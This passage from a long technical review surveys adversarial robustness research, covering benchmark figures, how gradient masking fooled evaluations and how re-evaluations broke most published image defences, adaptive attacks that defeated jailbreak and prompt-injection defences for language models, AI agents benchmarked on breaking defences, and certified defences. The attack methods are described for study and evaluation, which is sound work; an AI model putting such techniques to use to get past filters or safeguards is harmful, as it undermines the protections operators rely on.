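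Robust networks also make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel compared the two kinds and found that RobustBench's 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks average 87.5% accuracy on clean pictures, 12 points below the best ordinary network's 99.5%. That average includes old and weak entries, one of them almost 55 points below the best. The gap averages 5.9 points among the ten most robust networks, and is also 5.9 points for the record-holder, which scores 93.6%. The record-holder therefore gets 6.4% of clean pictures wrong, about 13 times the best ordinary network's 0.5%.

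Robust training accounts for only part of this accuracy gap, because robustness researchers tend to use network designs that were never the most accurate. On average, robust networks score 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 7.9 points lower when only identical designs are compared. Nobody has published a score for the record-holding network's design under ordinary training, so the accuracy lost in that case is uncertain. The comparison may also understate the loss for networks trained on millions of synthetic images, because their ordinary counterparts were usually trained without them.

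Robust training now reduces accuracy on clean pictures less than it used to. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 87.3% on clean pictures, and clean and robust accuracy have both risen since then, whether or not a trade-off between them is theoretically unavoidable.

By a rough calculation, the record-holder makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary network only if attackers supply more than about 7.3% of the pictures. This assumes that the ordinary network gets 99.5% of clean pictures right and every attacked picture wrong. If attackers supply a share q of the pictures, the ordinary network is right on 99.5% × (1 − q) of them and the record-holder on 93.6% × (1 − q) + 75.28% × q, which are equal at that threshold. Gilmer and colleagues reported almost the same threshold, 7.1%, in 2018 for a much earlier defence. An operator who expects a smaller share of attacked pictures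 would do better with the ordinary network, unless the mistakes that attackers cause are much more harmful than the rest.

Results are worse on harder tasks than on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 record alone gives too favourable a view of the field. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison scores 44.8% under attack and 75.1% on clean pictures, while the best ordinary network scores 96.1% on clean pictures. On ImageNet, where RobustBench allows changes only half as large, the corresponding figures are 62.1%, 78.8% and 91.0%.

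### Whether the benchmark was the right target

All these figures are for an attacker who changes each pixel by no more than a small amount. Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers seldom have reason to limit themselves this way, and later evidence supports them. Talluri argues that real adversaries combine several kinds of change, such as moving parts of an image or compressing it, and cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the strongest attacks altered the images, because a large enough change makes any image unrecognizable.

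The pixel limit is meant to ensure that an altered picture still shows the same thing, but in the human study it failed to do so for about 7% of the test set. The benchmark therefore counts some changes that a good classifier should respond to, and it also leaves out most of what a real attacker could do. Bartoldson and colleagues want to redefine the attack to permit only pictures that still fit their labels.

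They worked on the problem anyway because an attacker with no limit can always choose to make a small change, so a classifier that fails against small changes also fails against the unlimited attacker. This is also the best reply to Gilmer and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset and find its lack of a strong defence concerning, because it suggests that making much larger models robust may be impractical or even impossible. A score of 75% after seven years of work and a great deal of computation is informative because the task was so restricted, although even 99% would have been little evidence of security against real attackers, as Gilmer and colleagues maintained.

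On the crowd-forecasting site Metaculus, 77 people forecast the harder goal by answering *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* At one point their combined median was August 2026, with the middle half of the distribution running from July 2024 to July 2029 and about a one-in-six chance of a date after 2030. The median date has now passed. The best network on RobustBench still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 under small changes alone, so the median was too early unless someone has built a far better classifier without submitting it. The goal could still be met within the later part of the range, but that would take much faster progress than the leaderboard has recorded since 2017.

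## Why published defences failed when attacked again

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers, and some reported robust accuracy far above what adversarial training achieves. Most of those defences failed when someone else designed an attack specifically for them. Four large re-evaluations between 2017 and 2025 covered 44 defences for image classifiers and language models, and 42 of the defences were much weaker than their papers had claimed. Usually, a defence could pass the original test without being robust.

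### How gradient masking misleads a test

When a defence masks the gradient, an attack such as PGD stalls, and the evaluator records robustness that is not there.

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "cat" whenever a certain score is above zero. One picture scores 0.50, each level of added brightness lowers the score by 0.10, and the attacker may change the brightness by up to eight levels. PGD follows the slope of the score, and after six levels the score is −0.10 and the label is wrong. Now suppose the defender rounds the score to the nearest 0.01. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a tiny change leaves the rounded score at 0.50. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD stays where it started. But brightening the picture by six levels still lowers the score to −0.10. To find the slope again, an attacker only has to brighten the picture by one whole level and compare the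 two scores, 0.50 and 0.40.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence that masked its gradients by accident. Its last step took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. On a computer it made the gradients unstable, and removing the step broke the defence. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, disrupted the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so even tiny changes to a picture made the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training added. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

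*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients and gives a way round each.

- Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. If the step returns roughly the picture it received, the attacker can run the real defence forwards but ignore the step when computing the gradient.
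- Others change the picture or the network at random each time, so a gradient computed for one draw is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages over many draws.
- A third group passes the picture through a very long chain of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Here the attacker can rewrite the problem in other variables and avoid the chain.

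Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking. It is likely if a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or if an attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access. Other signs are that random guessing finds failures the gradient attack missed, that a larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attacker, or that the attack still fails on some pictures when there is no limit. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not catch every case, but researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list is not a conclusive test.

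### Three rounds of attacks on image defences

The first large re-evaluation dealt with detectors, which try to recognise altered pictures and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) took ten detectors from seven papers of the previous year and wrote a new attack objective for each. All ten failed. The properties that supposedly set altered pictures apart from natural ones were not intrinsic to altered pictures. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports that several of the detectors had worked well against attackers unaware of them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on three combinations of weak defences and concludes that combining defences adds little to the resilience of the separate parts.

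Athalye and colleagues then examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access and did not rely on a mathematical proof. Seven masked their gradients. The new attacks kept to the limits each paper had set, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The table gives robust accuracy for four of these defences. The first and last results are for CIFAR-10 and the other two are for ImageNet, so the rows are not comparable.

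| Defence | What it does | Reported | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the picture with an image generator | 46% | 9% |

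One of the warning signs was already in the paper on thermometer encoding, where attacks transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. The paper on random resizing described a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging over the random changes.

Almost none of the defences in the 2017 study had faced an adaptive attack from their own designers, but a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. To test whether the newer defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, and most did no better than an undefended network. The designers of twelve agreed that the attack worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

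Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences, so they blamed the way researchers had tested them. Many researchers had reused an "adaptive" attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. One detector, for example, added random noise to a picture and checked whether the network's scores changed more than they would for a natural picture. Its published detection rate was 71.4%. But standard attacks produce pictures that the network either barely misclassifies or misclassifies with unusual confidence, and the detector relied on those two patterns. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture so that the network gave it the same scores as an ordinary picture from another category. The detector then caught at most 17% of attacks, and none after they refined the attack further.

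### Why adversarial training survived

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the results of two of the nine ICLR defences, both of which used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other was a variant with a reported accuracy of only about 16%, under a smaller limit on changes to the image.

PGD training leaves the gradient usable, and the attack used in training was close to the strongest one known, so the network had already been trained on images much like those in the test. Mądry and colleagues had also claimed only a modest figure, after running all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The method survived partly because its inventors had measured it properly, but the network still failed on about half of the attacked images.

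Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added defence weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only that weakened attack. Talluri cites later work showing that TRADES, a popular version of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings even without an added defence.

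### AutoAttack and the limits of a standard test

Designing a new attack for every defence is slow and depends on the attacker's skill. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench scores, as a minimum standard that needs no manual tuning. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and, as Talluri recounts, found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

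A fixed test catches careless evaluation, but it doesn't adapt to each defence, and Tramèr and colleagues had insisted the same year that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Later defences supported their view. In diffusion purification, an image generator adds noise to a picture and then removes it, which is meant to remove the attack too. The results looked strong until researchers found that the tests had computed the gradients wrongly and sampled the random process too few times. When they corrected both errors, the robustness collapsed.

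### The same mistakes with language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged that tests of language-model defences were worse than tests of image defences had been a decade earlier. Most papers used a fixed list of old jailbreaks or a general-purpose attack algorithm run with little computing power. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, each with methods adapted to it. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack a model that reads it.

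Most of the twelve papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that reworded the model's instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% on a standard test to above 95%. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters let through over 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence relied on a secret check, but attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about it and 95% of the time once they knew how it worked.

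Human attackers did better than automated ones. The team ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively beat every defence they faced. On a subset of cases where the two could be compared, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, taken together, 100%. Automated attacks had done better on images, because PGD takes little compute and is better than any human at finding pixel changes that fool a classifier. Text can't be changed in the small, continuous steps that PGD relies on, so Rando and colleagues doubt that defenders of language models can search for strong attacks automatically, as defenders of image classifiers could. A designer who wants a convincing test has to find skilled people to carry it out.

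Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The results therefore show that these defences do not survive adaptive attack, but they provide much less evidence about whether any would deter an attacker with little money or patience. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

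### AI agents that break defences

If breaking defences mostly requires applying known techniques carefully, AI agents might be able to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this. They filtered about 612,000 research papers down to 211 distinct image defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours' effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the code and 1,000 pictures, which it has to alter within the usual limit. It succeeds if the defended network's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

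In the first version, from March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The conference version that July, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reported 79% and 30% for Claude Opus 4, and 87% and 37% for the best group of agents working together. No scores from 2026 appear to be public. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

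Messy software stopped the agents more often than robustness did, so their low scores on real code do not mean that the real defences were stronger. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the form an attack needs, obtained gradients from 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that version did not contain. The agents also failed to get round masked gradients when a one-step attack worked but a longer one did not. Memory probably explains little of the score. Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped.

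Agents now also devise attack algorithms of their own, and those in *Claudini* (2026) outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

### Whether the next defence will break too

Adversarial training held up in 2018, so it is slightly wrong to say, as many people do, that every past defence broke and the next one therefore will. But 42 failures out of 44 would still be strong evidence for that prediction if the 44 were a fair sample of defences, including future ones.

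Attackers might have picked weak papers. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 2018 study, which covered every accepted paper of a certain kind. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences by hand, but they chose from leading conferences and reported on every defence they had initially selected. Their rule of one defence per idea is a bigger concern, because adversarial training, the approach with the best record, has dozens of variants and so gets little weight in their sample.

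Publication incentives distort the record in both directions. As Carlini and colleagues note, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. A failed attack would be hard to publish, which makes the defences that survive less visible. But few people do this work, and many weak defences have probably never faced a serious attack. Carlini, who co-authored all four re-evaluations, said in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that his own papers had probably broken more image defences than everyone else's combined. He also said he had broken a defence from a leading security conference in an hour or two by recognising a pattern of failure he already knew.

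A defence that appears to raise robust accuracy by thirty points attracts more interest than one that raises it by one, and a faulty test can easily produce a thirty-point gain. Journals and conferences that favour striking results will therefore publish more papers with faulty tests, even if their reviewers are careful. Part of the failure rate among published defences reflects this selection rather than the difficulty of defence itself.

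"Broken" defences also failed to different degrees. One of the ICLR defences, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of attacked digits correctly. A defence that fails against an attacker with full access might still hinder one who can only send inputs. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) called this an open question for the thirteen defences in the 2020 study. But partial protection helps little when an attacker can easily retry. In the interview, Carlini said that an attacker facing 70% robust accuracy should try four times, since one of the attempts will probably work.

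Some results from 2026 look better for defenders. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which AI attackers adjust to a model's earlier replies, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first turn and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. The increase is large, but the final rate is still far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached. In *AgentDyn* (2026), hand-written adaptive prompt injections succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time against three recent models, and the paper concludes that attack development now lags behind defence development. This may be true, but many earlier defences had equally low figures before a stronger team attacked them, and a few hand-written attacks are a much weaker test than a contest with 500 people. *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts its injections to the defence, tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed benchmarks often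 overestimate them. Many of the ten were either insecure or made the model considerably less useful.

Judging by the record, a defence will very probably break if its paper reports near-perfect robustness and the only evidence is that standard attacks failed. The record is a weaker guide to defences that make modest claims and have already withstood skilled outsiders with full access, because there have been so few of them. It is almost no guide to defences that come with a mathematical proof, and Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study because they had one.

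## The hope that mathematical certificates would scale

Researchers working on provable defences wanted to end the cycle in which one group publishes a defence and another breaks it. By 2019 they could give guarantees for large networks on full-size photographs, and they have since extended them to many more pictures. The guarantees are sound, but they cover only small changes measured in a particular way. Nobody has found a comparable measure for the many ways of wording a harmful request.

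### The case for proofs

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, listed defences that attackers had beaten and called the situation "untenable". They considered the attackers to be winning because a high-stakes system that is fooled even once may do great harm. They argued that classifiers needed a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the network. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) expressed this hope in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* when they asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?"

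A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input, within a stated limit, alters a network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. Unlike robust accuracy, it cannot be lowered by a better attack.

Training with a certifier also changes what the network learns. PGD may miss the worst point, so adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out that this can mislead training, because the networks that look best may be those on which the attack does worst. Training with a certifier minimises an overestimate instead, which steers it away from networks where the estimate is poor.

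Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, gave an example of an attack that PGD missed. They ran PGD on a picture of an "eight" for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, and a small network still classified the picture correctly. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit found a version that the network classified as a "two".

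Exact searches like this could take hours for one input, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. Researchers therefore turned to approximate bounds, which may fail to certify a robust input but never certify a vulnerable one.

### How bounds pass through a network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest such method. It computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, one layer at a time. Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons. One computes 2x and the other computes x + 0.1, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network subtracts the second output from the first to get a score, and labels the input "cat" if the score is positive.

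Suppose x is 0.5 and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. Then x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the first neuron between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0.5 and 0.7. The score is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the answer is always "cat" and the input gets a certificate.

Now suppose the attacker can change x by up to 0.2. The first neuron lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, so the lower bound on the score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the method cannot certify the input. But the input is robust, because the score equals 2x − (x + 0.1) = x − 0.1, which stays between 0.2 and 0.6. The lower bound is too low because it combines the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, which would require x to be 0.3 and 0.7 at once. The method's range for the score, from −0.2 to 1.0, is three times too wide. Later layers start from these inflated ranges, so the error compounds.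 If each of ten layers tripled the range, the final one would be about 59,000 times too wide.

Wong and Kolter tracked how the neurons depend on each other. They approximated a neuron only where its input could be either positive or negative, allowing every output inside a triangle that contains the true ones. This turns the search for the worst case into a linear program, which can be solved efficiently, and they showed how to bound its answer with one backward pass through a modified network. In the example, neither neuron's input can be negative, so their linear program would give the exact range. On handwritten digits with a limit of 0.1, they proved that no attack could push the error rate above 5.8%. Raghunathan and colleagues, whose method handled only one hidden layer, had proved an upper bound of 35%.

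Gowal and colleagues then got better results from the cruder intervals. Computing them takes about as much computation as two passes through the network, so they could train larger networks. They also raised the limit gradually from zero during training, and the networks adapted until the intervals were fairly tight. On digits with a limit of 0.3, they certified about 92% accuracy, more than the 88% to 89% that Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept under attack.

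Certification again worked better on digits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 32% accuracy, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured under PGD. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with a perturbation limit of only 1/255, they certified about 6%. This was well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but too low for the classifier to be useful.

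Most of these methods also worked poorly on networks that had not been trained for them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), also by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, presented a tighter bound that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained for it.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) built on earlier work by Lécuyer and others. Its method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer, without analysing the inside of the network. The noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. It is much larger than the attacker's change and tends to mask it.

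To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose there are two labels and the classifier calls 90% of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who shifts the picture by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the vote can move. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, out of all those that give 90% "cat" votes on the original, would give the fewest after the shift. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with all the "dog" votes on the far side. For that classifier, the share of "cat" votes falls from p to

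Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the shift, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ at 0.5, a shift of length 0.3 could cut the vote from 90% to about 75%, but no lower. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With more than two labels, let pA be the probability of the most common label under noise and pB that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change within a radius of

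R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. An attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly can alter each value by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is 0.42 of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. An attacker who alters only 100 values can move each by about 16 steps. The per-pixel limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, 4/255, permits changes of length up to 6.1, almost ten times the 0.64 radius.

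Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. A larger radius requires either a more consistent vote or more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise. If the classifier called 99% of the copies "cat" instead of 90%, the radius in the example would grow from 0.64 to 1.16.

For a real network, researchers have to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and a cautious statistical bound, so each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Labelling a picture without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't prevent an attacker from pushing a picture towards a tied vote, which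 can make the classifier abstain far more often.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, so it could benefit from progress elsewhere in machine learning. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy of an image before an existing classifier labelled it. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) cleaned each copy 40 times with different random seeds and took a vote among the resulting labels.

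Better tests cannot overturn these results the way they overturned the results for diffusion purification. The theorem treats the diffusion model and the classifier together as one unknown function, and it assumes nothing about how well either resists attack.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several ℓ2 radii, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second row comes from a re-run by Xiao and colleagues, which gave slightly higher ImageNet accuracy than the original paper reported.

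| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61 | 43 | 49 | 37 | 29 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose by almost 29 points in under four years, far faster than adversarial training improved on CIFAR-10. Progress then seems to have slowed. One set of ImageNet results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5, close to the 2022 figures. Certification is so slow that researchers often test only about 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so the differences from 2022 may be noise.

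Accuracy also falls quickly as the radius grows. Xiao and colleagues reported certified accuracy on ImageNet of 42.2% at radius 2.0 and 25.8% at radius 3.0. The usual per-pixel limit permits changes with twice the length of a 3.0 radius.

Some secondary accounts get the units wrong. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, gives the radii in the DensePure paper as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255 and calls the larger one imperceptible. The radii in the DensePure paper are actually 0.5 and 1.5, which are 255 times as large. A change of length 1.5 could turn two pixel values from black to white, although it would be very hard to see if spread over a whole picture.

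These gains took a lot of computation. DensePure runs ten denoising steps in each of its 40 repetitions, so 10,000 noisy copies of one picture would need four million steps. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports 10^8 to 10^9 network evaluations for a single CIFAR-10 picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices, with higher certified accuracy. The formula treats part of the network as linear near each picture. The paper offers a theoretical justification for this, but its bound is for an approximation of the network's votes, so its accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

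Other researchers build networks that are easy to certify from the start. They limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For example, if the gap between the top two scores is 1 and an input change of length 1 can shrink that gap by at most 2, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer. This method needs no sampling, and its guarantee is certain instead of 99.9% likely. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes such networks as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at the standard per-pixel limit of 8/255.

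Lipschitz networks have been weakest on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales them to billions of parameters and reports clear gains from making them deeper and wider, though it measured those trends on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Tests of Lipschitz networks also commonly use a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), while tests of smoothing often use a radius of 1.

More training data also improves certified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, cites a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. Generated images have added up to 8% in some cases. The review expresses doubt that anyone can keep adding data indefinitely, since each further gain of the same size requires twice as much new data as the last.

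### What the guarantees leave out

Certificates have ended the arms race in one restricted sense. If an image has a valid certificate for a given radius, no future attack within that radius can change the model's answer, which is a guarantee no empirical defence can offer.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows that no change to the input within a given radius will change the answer, but not that the answer is right. A classifier that calls every picture a "cat" would get a certificate for every picture at any radius. An attacker can also move a picture well past the certified radius, into a region where the network is consistently wrong, and the altered picture will then have its own certificate. Attackers who can see the certificates can also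 skip the certified region when they search for changes that fool the network. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

Wong and Kolter had already acknowledged that a certified answer may be wrong. They had also shown that their check flags every altered picture that lies within the limit of an original with a different label, though it also raises some false alarms. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker stays within the certified radius. Their objection therefore matters mainly when the attacker can exceed it, and real attackers usually can. A rotation of a few degrees or a sideways shift changes many pixels by large amounts, so most certificates do not cover it.

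The theorems remain correct, but they cover far fewer changes than an attacker can make. Better bounds or more computation could certify larger radii, but would still not cover changes that seem trivial to a person but are large by the chosen distance measure.

### Certificates for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the natural way to measure a change is to count the tokens that an attacker adds, deletes or replaces. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues used this measure in a method called erase-and-check. The method deletes tokens from a prompt in many different ways, runs a filter for harmful content on the original and every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

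Suppose the filter recognises a certain harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. The method deletes the last 20 tokens one at a time and checks the prompt after each deletion. One of these versions must be the original request, so the filter is guaranteed to catch it. This takes only 21 checks, including one of the full prompt. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows very fast with the number of insertions the method must cover. A 100-token prompt has 166,751 versions with up to three tokens deleted, and more than 10^20 with up to 20 deleted.

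Extra checks also increase false alarms. If the filter flagged 1% of harmless texts and the checks were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower because the versions are nearly identical, but still above 1%.

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues also introduced in 2023, is closer to randomized smoothing. It randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority. It targets jailbreaks that depend on a precise string of characters found by automated search, because these often stop working after a few random changes. Its guarantee assumes that changing a certain number of characters in the string makes the attack fail. This makes it considerably weaker than the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues, which needed no such assumption about the attack. The assumption may not hold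 for a jailbreak in ordinary prose, which is still readable with a few typing errors.

Neither method covers rewording. An attacker can translate a request or put it into a story, changing every token but keeping the purpose. Raising the number of token changes allowed doesn't solve the problem, because changing a few words can also reverse the meaning. "How do I start a fire?" and "How do I put out a fire?" differ by only a few tokens, while a paraphrase of either may share hardly any words with it. Any limit wide enough to include the paraphrases would include many requests with a different purpose. Measuring distance by meaning would require a model to judge meaning, and an attacker could then try to fool that model.

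Even within its limit, erase-and-check can't be more reliable than its filter. The proof shows that the kind of disguise it covers won't help an attacker, but only testing can show whether the filter recognises the undisguised request.

### Proofs about whole systems

Some researchers reply that certifiers chose the wrong property to prove, because a label that stays the same under small changes to the input is only a stand-in for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes an alternative with three components: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Its co-authors include Christian Szegedy, lead author of the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples.

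Certifying a network's outputs, such as plans or programs, has an advantage over certifying a classifier, because nobody needs to analyse the network itself. A system could require the network to supply a proof with each output and refuse to act on any output whose proof fails. An attacker might still fool the network, but the system would reject the harmful output. The approach looks most promising where engineers can specify exactly what they want, for example that a program never reads memory it isn't authorised to access.

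The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues is harder to apply to misuse of a chatbot. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, so the specification would have to define harm, which the token-counting methods avoid doing. The proof also doesn't cover anything an attacker can do that the world model omits, just as a certificate for pixel changes doesn't cover a rotated picture. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the world model, so the proposal's success depends on whether people can build models accurate enough for the uses they care about.

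## The argument that adversarial vulnerability cannot be removed

Every remedy tried so far has left some vulnerability, and around 2018 several groups set out to prove that no remedy could remove it completely. These researchers were often also trying to build robust networks. Goodfellow co-wrote one of the papers, and Mądry co-wrote two others. The theorems are correct, but each assumes something about the data, the classifier or the attacker that may not be true of real systems.

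### Rare mistakes that lie close to everything

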